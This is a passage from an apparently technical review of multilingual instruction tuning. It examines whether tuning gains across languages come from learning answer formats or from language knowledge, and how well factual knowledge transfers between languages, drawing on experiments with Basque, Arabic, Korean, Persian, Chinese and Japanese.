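Training on 50,000 machine-translated examples made the models follow instructions less reliably, even though their answers came closer to the reference texts. A test based on overlap with those texts would miss this decline. EuroAlpaca beat the plain translation in all 200 combinations of model and language. A study that varies only the number of machine-translated examples may therefore be measuring the gradual effect of tasks broken by translation.

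Developers had already instruction-tuned all four models, so the experiment doesn't test how many examples a base model needs. It does suggest how much current small models can still gain from tuning. Fifty thousand repaired examples raised the average by only 0.04, and Llama 3.2 improved from 0.305 to 0.310. In Faroese, a low-resource language, Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini went from 0.164 to 0.197. If tuning alone could easily make up for thin pretraining, that gain would probably have been larger, although LoRA at rank 16 and a low learning rate may have limited how much the model could learn.

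The quality of the Faroese examples may also be a limit. Sant and colleagues acknowledge that their examples can be no better than Gemma 4's knowledge of each language. On the 20 languages their set shares with Bactrian-X, Bactrian-X gave slightly higher scores for following instructions, 0.401 against 0.385. They suggest this is because Bactrian-X's answers were written directly in the target language instead of translated.

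### Raw text or instructions in Basque

Heavy tuning can improve fluency, but continued pretraining on ordinary text seems more direct. In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B on four passes through about 1.5 billion tokens of Basque text, with some English mixed in to prevent forgetting. They tested the base models before any instruction tuning. Latxa, an earlier Basque model, started from Llama 2.

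| Base model | Added Basque text | Basque grammar | MMLU in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 60.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque version | Yes | 89.2 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 67.9 | 63.7 |
| Latxa 7B | Yes | 89.3 | 34.4 |

The grammar test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50. Training on Basque text raised the grammar score by nearly 29 points, while using a model almost nine times as large raised it by 7. Size helped more on the 270-question knowledge test, where the larger model scored 15 points higher and training on Basque text added about 5 points, or only 13 more correct answers. Latxa 7B had excellent grammar but the lowest knowledge score of the four models, presumably because its base model, Llama 2, contained less knowledge to begin with.

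These results fit the pretraining-limit prediction that fluency depends on text in the target language, while general knowledge depends on pretraining as a whole. Local knowledge may also depend on text in the target language. On Basque trivia questions, the added text raised the score from 44.5 to 56.2, close to the larger model's 60.2.

Instructions can partly replace raw text. In Sainz and colleagues' experiment, Basque text mattered less when the training included Basque instructions, so the model was evidently learning some Basque from the instructions. The researchers had produced these by training a model on Basque text and then using it to translate instructions from English. Bactrian-X likewise passes on ChatGPT's command of each language. Tuning data can thus give a model fluency it didn't get from its own pretraining, but another model usually had to learn that fluency from raw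 text first.

### Teaching the language or using what is there

Changing the loss offers another way to examine what tuning does in low-resource languages. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) compares the standard loss, $-\log p$, with the simpler $-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. During training, each loss pushes up the model's score for that token with a force of

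$$1-p \quad \text{for } -\log p, \qquad\qquad p(1-p) \quad \text{for } -p$$

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the standard loss exerts a force of 0.1 and the second loss 0.09, almost the same. At a probability of 0.01, the forces are 0.99 and 0.0099, a hundredfold difference. The second loss therefore mostly reinforces tokens that already had a high probability, while the standard loss also trains the model to produce tokens that had a low one.

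The paper reports results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Marathi, Telugu, Nepali, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, languages in which both models were very weak. In every language, the standard loss did substantially better with both models than reinforcing their existing preferences. If tuning only had to select among things the models could already do, that approach should have worked reasonably well. The result suggests that the models needed to learn something new, but the test used knowledge and reasoning questions and did not measure fluency.

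Developers who want fluent answers in such a language may do better to rely on pretraining for fluency and keep later training from damaging it. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) proposes a way to do this for Norwegian. The base model first trains on Norwegian text, then briefly undergoes instruction tuning in English. Finally, it writes its own Norwegian answers and learns from judgements of them. It never trains on translated or otherwise unnatural Norwegian, so a judge that writes poor Norwegian can guide it without passing on its mistakes.

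## Do gains across languages come from format or from knowledge of the language?

Tuning a model in one language often raises its test scores in many others. On multiple-choice tests, most of the rise can come from learning the answer format, which helps in every language the model can already read. Even after the model learns the format, its scores remain much lower in languages it learned little of in pretraining.

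*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports tuning many models on English data alone and testing them on English, Chinese and Japanese versions of MMLU. Gains in the three languages correlated strongly, which the researchers describe as substantial transfer. The models may have reasoned better in all three languages, but all three tests also ask for a choice between a few labelled options, so a model that only gets better at choosing a label will gain on all of them.

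### The same question in two formats

In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter or number. In a cloze test, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. *OLMES* (2024) tracked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on both versions of MMLU during pretraining. The multiple-choice score stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion tokens, while the cloze score was already informative. The model had evidently learned some of the answers before it could pick the right letter. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports that, for nearly all the models tested, the better format also depends on the task.

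*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) showed how much such training can distort comparisons. It tested 56 base models in English. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8k. Both leads shrank to half a point after every model was tuned on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for maths.

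So much maths data may have taught the older models some maths as well as the format. A second experiment avoids this problem. The newer models had no significant lead on the cloze versions of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU, apparently only because they were better at multiple choice.

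Some base models were probably trained to follow instructions during pretraining, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the developers of Qwen and some other models add instruction data to the pretraining text. This complicates any test of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because these base models have already had some of the training that the hypothesis attributes to tuning.

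Errors in a test or its scoring can also make low scores misleading. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) traces part of the gap in scores between languages on MGSM, a set of translated maths problems, to faulty translations and to software that failed to find the answer in a model's reply. In one English problem, every second glass costs 60% of the $5 price, but the German version applies that discount to every glass after the first. Ten glasses therefore cost $40 in English and $32 in German, so a model that understands the German perfectly is marked wrong against the English answer.

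### Arabic tuning, tested in six other languages

In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) tried to separate the effect of format from that of language. They tuned seven models on reading questions in Arabic and tested them in three other Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three non-Semitic ones (Japanese, Korean and French). The Semitic languages should benefit most if tuning improves knowledge of Arabic grammar or vocabulary, whereas all six should benefit if it teaches the format of the test.

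The questions came from Belebele, a benchmark with the same short passages and four-option questions in more than 120 languages. The tuning set had 4,800 items, 800 in each of six Arabic dialects, and included none of the test questions in any language. The models were trained with LoRA to output a single digit, the number of the correct option. Each digit carries at most two bits, so the answers contained no more than 9,600 bits, and the models never had to predict any Arabic text during tuning. A model is unlikely to learn much Arabic this way, and even less likely to learn much Korean.

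To score a model, the researchers gave it the prompt $c$, added the string $a$, "ANSWER:", and compared the probabilities of the four digits $d$:

$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid c, a)$$

The digit with the highest score counted as the answer, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy over the six languages and the average gain in each group, all in percentage points.

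| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain, related languages | Gain, unrelated languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3 | 78.8 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.5 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.8 | 74.2 | 4.0 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 75.2 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0 | 76.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 84.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 88.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

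OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models improved greatly, while the other five models barely changed. After training on Arabic, GPT-OSS-120B gained 33 points in French and 32 in Korean. It gained 44 points in Hebrew and 41 in Maltese, but only 22 in Amharic.

Only Qwen3-8B-Base is strictly a base model. Before any tuning, it did about as well as Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had tuned. Its developers may have included similar questions in pretraining, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect of many newer models, or it may have inferred the format from the prompt.

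### Did the related languages gain more?

At first sight they did, by 10.9 points on average against 6.5 in the unrelated languages. But they also started much lower, at 59.9% against 82.7%, and so had more room to improve. Haj Ahmed and colleagues used regression to separate the two effects. They had 42 data points, one for each model in each language. With starting accuracy as the only predictor, the fitted line is

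$$\text{gain} = 40.65 - 0.448 \times \text{starting accuracy}$$

Each extra point of starting accuracy predicts about 0.45 points less gain. A model that starts at 50% should gain about 18 points, and one that starts at 90% should gain almost nothing. Starting accuracy alone accounts for 48% of the variation in gains. The researchers then added a term $R$, which is 1 for a related language and 0 for an unrelated one:

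$$\text{gain} = 52.34 - 0.554 \times \text{starting accuracy} - 8.23\,R$$

The languages in Arabic's family started 22.8 points lower than the others, which by this equation should have given them an extra gain of about 12.6 points. They actually gained only 4.4 points more, so after correcting for their lower start, belonging to Arabic's family was a disadvantage of 8.2 points.

Relatedness is unlikely to do harm, so the amount of pretraining text is a more likely explanation. Amharic and Maltese are much rarer online than Japanese, Korean or French, so the models had less ability in them for tuning to bring out. Hebrew has more text online, and its results were similar to those of the unrelated languages. Tuning removed 75% of GPT-OSS-120B's errors in Hebrew, 79% in French and 73% in Korean, but only 31% in Amharic. Hebrew, like Arabic, is written in a consonant-based alphabet, but a separate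 regression found an advantage of only 4.9 points for this type of script, with a standard error of 4.2.

The regression is weaker evidence than its 42 data points suggest. Thirty of them come from the five models that barely changed, with gains between −2 and 7 points, so the slope depends mostly on the two GPT-OSS models. The regression also ignores why a starting score is low. Qwen3-8B started at 44% in Amharic and gained nothing, though the first equation predicts a gain of 21 points. It already scored 92% in French, so it could clearly handle the test format, and its low Amharic score came from weak knowledge of the language. GPT-OSS-120B started at 58% in French and gained 33 points, though the equation predicts 15. Its low starting score was almost certainly due to the test format.

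### Reasoning instead of tuning

Haj Ahmed and colleagues checked this explanation without changing the weights. They let the untuned models write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, $r$, before the same scoring step, which made the score $\log p(d \mid c, r, a)$. Reasoning at test time adds no knowledge to the weights, so if it raises the French score as much as Arabic tuning does, the model must already have been able to read French well enough to answer.

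For the GPT-OSS models, it did. The smaller one averaged 81.3% with reasoning and 80.5% with tuning, having started at 58.5%. The larger one did even better with reasoning than with tuning, in every language:

| Language | GPT-OSS-120B, untuned | After Arabic tuning | Untuned, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 41 | 85 | 88 |
| Maltese | 32 | 73 | 90 |
| Amharic | 30 | 52 | 61 |
| Japanese | 55 | 84 | 92 |
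| Korean | 56 | 88 | 91 |
| French | 58 | 91 | 96 |

Models that gained little from tuning also gained little from reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 0.7 points and Qwen3-32B gained 0.3. The researchers conclude that tuning and reasoning fix the same problem: some models can find the answer but can't immediately give it as a digit.

However, similar gains may have different causes. Reasoning can help a model answer in the right format, but it can also help it understand a hard passage. In Maltese, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 65% to 81% with reasoning but fell to 63% after tuning. Haj Ahmed and colleagues think tuning failed to activate knowledge that the model had. But Qwen3-8B answered in the right format in French and Korean, so reasoning probably helped it understand the Maltese.

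The reasoning text also often stated the answer, as in "the correct answer is 3", so the scoring step could copy it. Copying makes a model more certain of whatever it wrote, right or wrong, so the researchers also measured the average probability on the correct option. Both models became more certain after reasoning, but reasoning raised that probability by 0.45 for GPT-OSS-120B and by only 0.02 for DeepSeek-V3.1, so GPT-OSS-120B must usually have reached the right answer in its reasoning.

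### How unusual were the GPT-OSS results?

OpenAI built the GPT-OSS models to reason before answering. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a chat format with separate channels for the reasoning and the final answer, and calls proper use of this format "critical" for the models' best performance. Haj Ahmed and colleagues used each model's recommended chat template, but in their standard test the models had to answer with a digit without reasoning first. The untuned scores for these two models therefore come from conditions they weren't trained for.

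OpenAI's own figures suggest that the larger model does much better in its usual format. At its lowest reasoning setting, it scored 79.6% in French on a professionally translated version of MMLU, which requires outside knowledge. Haj Ahmed and colleagues measured the 58% on questions whose answers depend on a short passage in the prompt. The two tests differ, but the passage questions should not be so much harder. Much of the 33-point gain in French probably just makes up for an awkward way of testing the model.

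That supports the researchers' warning about multiple-choice scores but makes the experiment less informative about ordinary tuning. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B can also reason before answering, yet they did well without doing so. The five models that the scoring method suited showed hardly any gain to attribute to either format or language.

The test also had only 100 questions per language. The 95% interval for GPT-OSS-120B's French gain runs from 23 to 43 points, so that effect is real, but most gains of a few points can't be distinguished from noise. One exception is the gain for DeepSeek-V3.1 in Amharic, where six wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong. Because the answers depend on the passage, the test measures reading and provides little evidence about stored facts. Haj Ahmed and colleagues accept that Arabic might help Hebrew more in open-ended writing or in tests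 of word formation, where the shared grammar matters more directly.

The Amharic results are the best evidence in this experiment that learning the format can only help so much. Neither tuning nor reasoning brought GPT-OSS-120B's Amharic score close to its French score, even though the model ran out of reasoning space on only 1% of Amharic questions. The remaining gap fits the pretraining-limit prediction, since the model presumably doesn't know Amharic well enough.

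### The language and structure of the prompt

Haj Ahmed and colleagues always wrote their prompts' instructions in Arabic, even when the passage and options were in French. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to follow that particular Arabic instruction. They reasonably consider this another kind of format learning, but it means that a format can be specific to a language.

In *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in Korean and English. They turned 51 Korean datasets into instructions to make a collection called KORANI, and used 62 datasets from an existing English collection. They tuned one copy of mT5, an older multilingual model from Google with up to 13 billion weights, on each collection. They then tested both copies on seven kinds of task left out of the tuning data, including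 summarising and judging the sentiment of reviews.

Each task is placed in a template, the fixed wording around the text. In the English collection, a typical summarising template gives the document first and then asks for a summary. Korean templates tend to state the task first, give the document, and then repeat the request. A model tuned on Korean templates and tested on English ones therefore has to handle a different order as well as a new language.

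Han and colleagues separated the two by giving the Korean-tuned model the same English test items in different templates:

| Model and templates | Average score on English tasks |
|---|---|
| mT5 before tuning | 40.5 |
| Korean-tuned, English templates | 48.1 |
| Korean-tuned, English templates translated into Korean | 51.4 |
| Korean-tuned, Korean templates with Korean structure | 54.1 |
| English-tuned, English templates | 56.9 |

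Matching the language of the template added 3.3 points and matching its structure added another 2.7, together closing about two-thirds of the gap to the English-tuned model. All three Korean-tuned rows used the same weights, so the improvement cannot come from new knowledge of English. The benefit varied by task. On deciding which words refer to the same thing, translating the template added 1.3 points and matching its structure added 7.9, while summarising gained nothing overall.

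In the other direction, the effect was sometimes large. The English-tuned model scored 51.0% on sentiment in Korean shopping reviews when the template was in Korean, barely above the untuned model's 50.0%. With an English template and the same Korean reviews, it scored 87.2%, higher than the Korean-tuned model's 84.1%. From the first score alone, one would have concluded that sentiment analysis did not transfer from English to Korean. Kew and colleagues' flat multiple-choice scores call for similar caution, because a test can miss an ability that another prompt would reveal.

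English templates did not always help. They lowered the English-tuned model's average score for Korean summaries from 21.9 to 17.3, which may be because the task requires writing Korean. Han and colleagues never tested structure without also changing the language, so they can't say how much structure alone would help. The two collections also contain different mixtures of tasks, which they acknowledge makes the Korean-tuned and English-tuned models harder to compare.

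Format also affected how well the model carried over a task it had learned in another language. When asked to judge whether one Korean sentence follows from another, a model tuned on both collections without examples of this task scored 44.5%. Adding English examples of the task raised the score to 58.4%, and adapting the templates of the English data to match the Korean ones raised it to 76.7%. The model learned most of what it needed for the Korean task from English sentences, but the gain was more than twice as large when the templates matched.

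## Does factual knowledge cross languages along with the format?

Facts cross languages much less reliably than the format of a helpful reply does. In small models trained under controlled conditions, a fact learned in English is of little use in Arabic or Persian. Large commercial models do much better but still fail to produce some facts in one language that they can produce in another, and tuning on more languages has so far done little to change this.

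### Three ways to lose a fact

Suppose a model names a chemist's birthplace correctly in English but gets it wrong in Persian. It may have stored the fact only with the English form of the chemist's name (separate storage). It may have stored the fact in a form that both languages share but fail to retrieve it when asked in Persian (failed retrieval). Or it may retrieve the right city but write its name in English or misspell it in Persian (faulty wording).

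Faulty wording is the easiest explanation to test. If the prompt already contains the fact, the model doesn't need to have stored it, so any remaining errors come from reading the prompt or wording the answer. Separate storage and failed retrieval are harder to tell apart. A model that succeeds after reasoning in English may be better able to retrieve a shared fact, or it may be translating the question and retrieving a fact it stored only in English. The most direct evidence on storage comes from experiments where researchers control the language in which each fact appears during training.

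### Performance, consistency and conductivity

*Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels at which a model's knowledge can agree across languages. Performance means similar accuracy in each language, consistency means giving the same answers to the same questions, and conductivity means retrieving in one language a fact learned in another. Only conductivity tests whether facts transfer between languages, because a model trained on text about Alexandria in both English and Chinese can score well on performance and consistency without transferring any.

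The researchers measured performance and consistency with multiple-choice questions in ten languages, about where cities are and when famous people were born or died. They express performance as accuracy above chance, relative to ChatGPT's in English. For consistency, let $n_X$ be the number of questions a model answers correctly in language $X$, and $n_{\text{en},X}$ the number it answers correctly in both $X$ and English:

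$$\text{consistency} = \frac{n_{\text{en},X}}{n_X}$$

Conductivity required facts that no model had seen, so they had ChatGPT invent 400 places on 20 continents and translate the names. They then tuned each model with LoRA on the translated names, on all 400 locations in English, and on half of the locations in one other language. The test asked about the remaining half in that other language. A model might learn in English that Tempest Hollow is in Vividora, learn that the German name of the place is Sturmhain, and then have to say in German where Sturmhain is. With $n_{\text{en}}$ for the number of correct answers in English, and 5% subtracted for guessing among 20 continents,

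$$\text{conductivity} = \max\left(\frac{n_{\text{en},X}}{n_{\text{en}}} - 0.05,\; 0\right)$$

The table gives the results for Chinese as percentages. Chinese Llama 2, like Chinese LLaMA, had continued pretraining on Chinese, and Baichuan2 was pretrained mainly on English and Chinese.

| Base model | Performance, English | Performance, Chinese | Consistency | Conductivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 79.3 | 7.5 | 83.3 | 0.0 |
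| Chinese LLaMA | 44.2 | 13.0 | 86.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 | 91.6 | 40.4 | 96.5 | 1.5 |
| Chinese Llama 2 | 79.8 | 45.9 | 95.4 | 0.5 |
| Baichuan2 | 86.3 | 65.8 | 94.1 | 0.0 |

Performance in Chinese ranged from 7.5% to 65.8%, while conductivity never rose above 2%. Gao and colleagues use "only shallowly" to describe this gap. More Chinese text helps a model answer in Chinese, but apparently because the model learns more facts from that text rather than transferring them from other languages.

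Instruction tuning had even less effect on conductivity. Conductivity from English to Chinese stayed at practically zero in both BayLing, a version of LLaMA tuned partly on Chinese, and Alpaca, which Stanford tuned on English. On everyday commonsense questions in Chinese, BayLing gained 22.4 points and Alpaca gained 6.7, but on facts about cities and people, BayLing gained only 2.1 points and Alpaca lost 3.0. The two tuned versions of Llama 2 in the study lost 11 to 15 points on the factual questions in Chinese, so tuning can make facts harder to retrieve.

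Facts transferred somewhat better to languages closer to English. Meta's tuned Llama 2 13B had a conductivity of 12% in French, 10.5% in Polish and 8% in German, but 0.5% in Russian and zero in Hebrew, Japanese and Chinese. Even in French, the model could give only 17% of the answers it knew in English, including lucky guesses.

Gao and colleagues suggest that models learned the same facts separately from overlapping texts in several languages, which would explain high consistency with low conductivity. But the high consistency scores are weaker evidence than they look. A model that answers nearly every English question correctly will score high on consistency however it does in Chinese, because almost every question it gets right in Chinese is one it also gets right in English.

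The conductivity test was also hard because the model had to translate the place, find its continent and translate that too. When the researchers asked about founding years, which need no translation, conductivity rose to 26% in German but stayed at about 1% in Chinese. So faulty wording probably caused some of the German failures, but not the Chinese ones. Neither full tuning instead of LoRA nor adding translations in the reverse direction helped overall. However, the invented facts came from a short round of tuning, and a model may store facts differently when they appear thousands of times in pretraining.

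### Removing Persian evidence from the training text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied real facts learned in pretraining. They started from an English base model with 572 million weights and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English to prevent forgetting. Before this second stage, they deleted evidence for 500 chosen facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, from the Persian data. If the model could still state such a fact in Persian, it had presumably learned it from English.

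They tried several ways of removing the evidence. The mildest deleted Persian sentences that mention both Einstein and Princeton, while the strictest deleted every sentence that mentions Einstein. In another version, they replaced those sentences with ones that kept his name but contained nothing about his life. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of Persian text at random but kept every sentence about the chosen subjects.

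For each fact, the model had to give the true sentence a higher probability than four false ones. The researchers chose the false answers to be tempting, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian poet's birthplace. Guessing would score 20%. The last two columns of the table show Persian accuracy separately for the facts the same model got right and wrong in English.

| Persian training text | Persian accuracy | If right in English | If wrong in English |
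|---|---|---|---|
| None (English base model) | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| No sentences with both subject and answer | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| No sentences with the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Neutral sentences about the subject | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |
| Random sentences deleted | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

The model scored 20.6 points above the English base model with the complete Persian text, and 6.4 points above it with every mention of the subjects removed. Deleting random text did not lower accuracy, so the drop came from the missing facts. Knowledge from English therefore accounts for perhaps a third of the improvement, though some of that third may come from the model reading Persian better and so guessing better.

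Some facts did cross, though. After the strictest deletion, the model was 15.5 points more accurate in Persian on facts it got right in English than on facts it got wrong in English. The difference was only 3.4 points for the English base model, so easier facts don't fully explain the gap. The score of 39.9% probably understates the transfer a little. The model got 51.6% right in English, but if it guessed whenever it didn't know, about a quarter of those correct answers were lucky guesses, with no knowledge to transfer.

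Facts transferred from English to Persian much more often when they were about names that appeared often in English. Facts about people and places with fewer than 1,000 English mentions hardly transferred. Of the facts the model got right in English about those with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, it also got 46% to 51% right in Persian. Facts about Persian culture transferred worst, at 25.0% against 41.5% for general facts. But the model had almost no knowledge of Persian culture to transfer, since it got only 21.1% of those facts right in English, about what guessing would give.

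The dependence on English frequency may help explain LLaMA's Chinese exam scores, since school subjects appear very often in English text. Scores can also rise when the wrong options are easy to reject. When Oji and colleagues replaced their tempting wrong answers with random ones, the score for facts known in English rose from 39.9% to 49.9%.

The experiment can't fully separate the possible causes of failure. Deleting every sentence about Einstein also deletes his name in Persian script, so the model has to connect an unfamiliar string of letters with a person it learned about in English. It may have stored the fact in a usable form but be unable to retrieve it from the Persian name. The neutral sentences were supposed to test this and lowered accuracy further, but they only made the Persian name familiar without linking it to the English one. Faulty wording is an unlikely cause because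 the model only had to compare finished sentences.

### Japanese medicine and English medicine

A shared benchmark might still miss what a model learned, since its questions may cover facts that weren't in the training data. Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation*, avoided this by making multiple-choice questions from the training text. They trained one copy of a bilingual model with 13 billion weights on the English versions of a set of biomedical abstracts, and another copy on the Japanese versions. Each copy went through half a billion tokens four times. The training text also included instruction examples that the researchers had produced from the abstracts.

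| Test | Trained on English | Trained on Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence close to the original | +23.5 | +30.2 |
| Answering a reworded question in the same language | +22.1 | +18.9 |
| Answering a question in the other language | +3.6 | +3.1 |

The gains in accuracy on reworded questions show that the model had learned facts and not just strings of words. Almost all of the benefit disappeared in the other language. Weak Japanese can't explain this, because the base model was already good at both languages.

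Training in one language made some new facts available in the other, but the model also forgot facts it had previously known there, so the net gains were small. Some questions may also have concerned details that appear in only one version of an abstract. The researchers tried adding translations and Japanese written in Latin letters, and found that transfer depended on the two languages sharing tokens. Transfer remained difficult even with good translations.

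### A hundred Arabic exposures for one in English

If shared tokens matter this much, models may store facts separately for each language from the beginning of pretraining. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models from scratch on equal amounts of text in two languages. They mixed in documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and the facts together covered every combination of these counts.

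They then fitted a line to the model's accuracy in language $A$, given the number of exposures $N_A$ and $N_B$ in the two languages:

$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

The ratio $\beta_B / \beta_A$ measures how much an exposure in the other language helps, relative to one in the language of the test. At 100%, the language a fact appears in makes no difference. For English and Arabic, averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9% in a model with 360 million weights. A hundred exposures to Cultramive in Arabic thus helped about as much as one in English. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion weights.

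To find the cause, the researchers created a second copy of English. They gave every token a twin with a different number and wrote half of the training text using only the twins. The two copies had the same words, grammar and word order, so the model only had to learn which tokens matched. It did not, and the ratio was −2.6%, which is zero within noise. A model with 7 billion weights did no better.

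The most natural explanation is that the model stores facts separately for each copy. Gaber and colleagues found that the two copies' embeddings had a similar overall structure, but the embeddings of matching tokens were not aligned. Forcing matching tokens to share half of their embeddings raised the ratio to 82.7%, while sharing a fifth raised it only to 8.6%. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings that could then change freely, the ratio was 78.6%, so training pushed them apart again. An earlier controlled study, *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), also traces such failures to separate representations that form very early in training.

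Real languages differ in more than their tokens. Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary before training, which raised the ratio from 0.9% to 12.6% but left most of the gap. Their models were small and trained on equal, modest amounts of two languages, so the figures may not hold for commercial models.

### How large models do

Results for large models are considerably better. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) collected 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages, then translated them into the other eleven. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, which German speakers can easily find out. Of the questions a model answers correctly in the original language, the transfer score is the share it also answers correctly in another.

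Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65.0% and GPT-4o 67.0%, while the small open models scored between 17% and 40%. Transfer depended heavily on script. Gemini 2.0 Pro recalled all of its German facts in Indonesian, an unrelated language that uses the same alphabet, but only 23.5% of its Portuguese facts in Japanese. This fits the idea that shared tokens help models connect the names across languages.

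The same researchers gave the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| Prompt | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 62.3 |
| General hint to use knowledge from another language | 64.4 |
| Name of the original language | 70.0 |
| Title of the article | 75.8 |
| Text of the article in the original language | 96.0 |

The model answered 96% of the questions correctly with the article in the prompt, so faulty wording can account for only about 4 of the 38 points it was missing without it. Naming the original language added almost 8 points without revealing anything about the answer, which is good evidence that the model had stored some facts it had failed to retrieve. Gains from giving the title are weaker evidence because a title can reveal the answer. For example, "Tobias Meister" is both a title on the German Wikipedia and the answer to the question about Brad Pitt.

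Transfer scores can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model answers every question correctly half the time in both languages, its transfer score is 50%, although it knows the facts equally well in both. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (2026). They fitted a line through zero to the success rates and used its slope to measure transfer. A slope of 1 means questions are equally easy in both languages.

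By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B both scored about 0.82 on the ECLeKTic questions. If they answered a question correctly half the time in its original language, they would answer it correctly about 41% of the time in another. The larger model's transfer score was higher, at 61 against 53.5, but only because it knew more facts to begin with. Across 20 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy in other languages rose almost linearly with accuracy in the original language. Bajpai and colleagues also find clear progress over time.

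### Facts that fail in English

Models do not always answer factual questions best in English. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, tested models on factual questions written in Chinese, Korean and Arabic, and on English translations of the same questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 71.7% correctly in Chinese but 61.2% in English, and the gap was about as large for Korean. Adding "Think in Chinese and answer in English" to the English questions raised the score to 64.4%, although the model then often answered in a language other than English. For Korean, the gain was less than 2 points. Machine translation may have distorted some of the English questions, so differences in knowledge may not explain the whole original gap.

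*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) separates regional facts that models miss in both the original language and English from those they miss in only one. Facts missed in both are concentrated in certain countries, and the models probably never learned them. Frontier models now miss regional facts more often when asked in English. Of the questions that each frontier model answered correctly in only one language, 61% to 73% were answered correctly in the original language. For open-weight models, the share ranged from 36% to 61%.

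Reasoning can recover some of these facts. In an example from *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), a model invents an answer when it reasons in English but finds the right one when it reasons in Japanese. Exploring several languages improved every model tested. A prompting method in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) also raised GPT-5's score for transfer from high-resource to low-resource languages, from 45.3% to as much as 50.9%. These gains are evidence that the knowledge was somewhere in the weights, but they don't show whether the models had failed to retrieve shared knowledge or had stored it separately by language, because the methods may have drawn on a different store.

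*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports that script is often a bigger barrier than language for current reasoning models. A small amount of tuning that taught models to consider a name's origin and other possible spellings brought modest improvements. Because the tuning taught a way of searching rather than the answers, it is more direct evidence of failed retrieval than most of the other results.

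### When the wording is at fault

Weaker models do fail to put facts they know into words. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a base model whose most common errors were incoherent answers, such as random numbers, the word "what" or mixtures of several languages. The model also answered in the wrong language, especially for proper names in languages that use the Latin alphabet. Tuning on multilingual facts, which was meant to share knowledge across languages, made this error more common for proper names.

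*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the fact in the prompt, so it hardly matters whether the model has stored it. Each model received two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language, and only the non-English article contained the answer. The researchers used facts from after each model's training data ended, to reduce the chance that it had already learned them. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 15.9 points more often when the question was in the non-English article's language than when it was in English. The gap was 12.1 points for Qwen3 8B and 18.2 for Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, but small or absent for closed models such as GPT-5.5.

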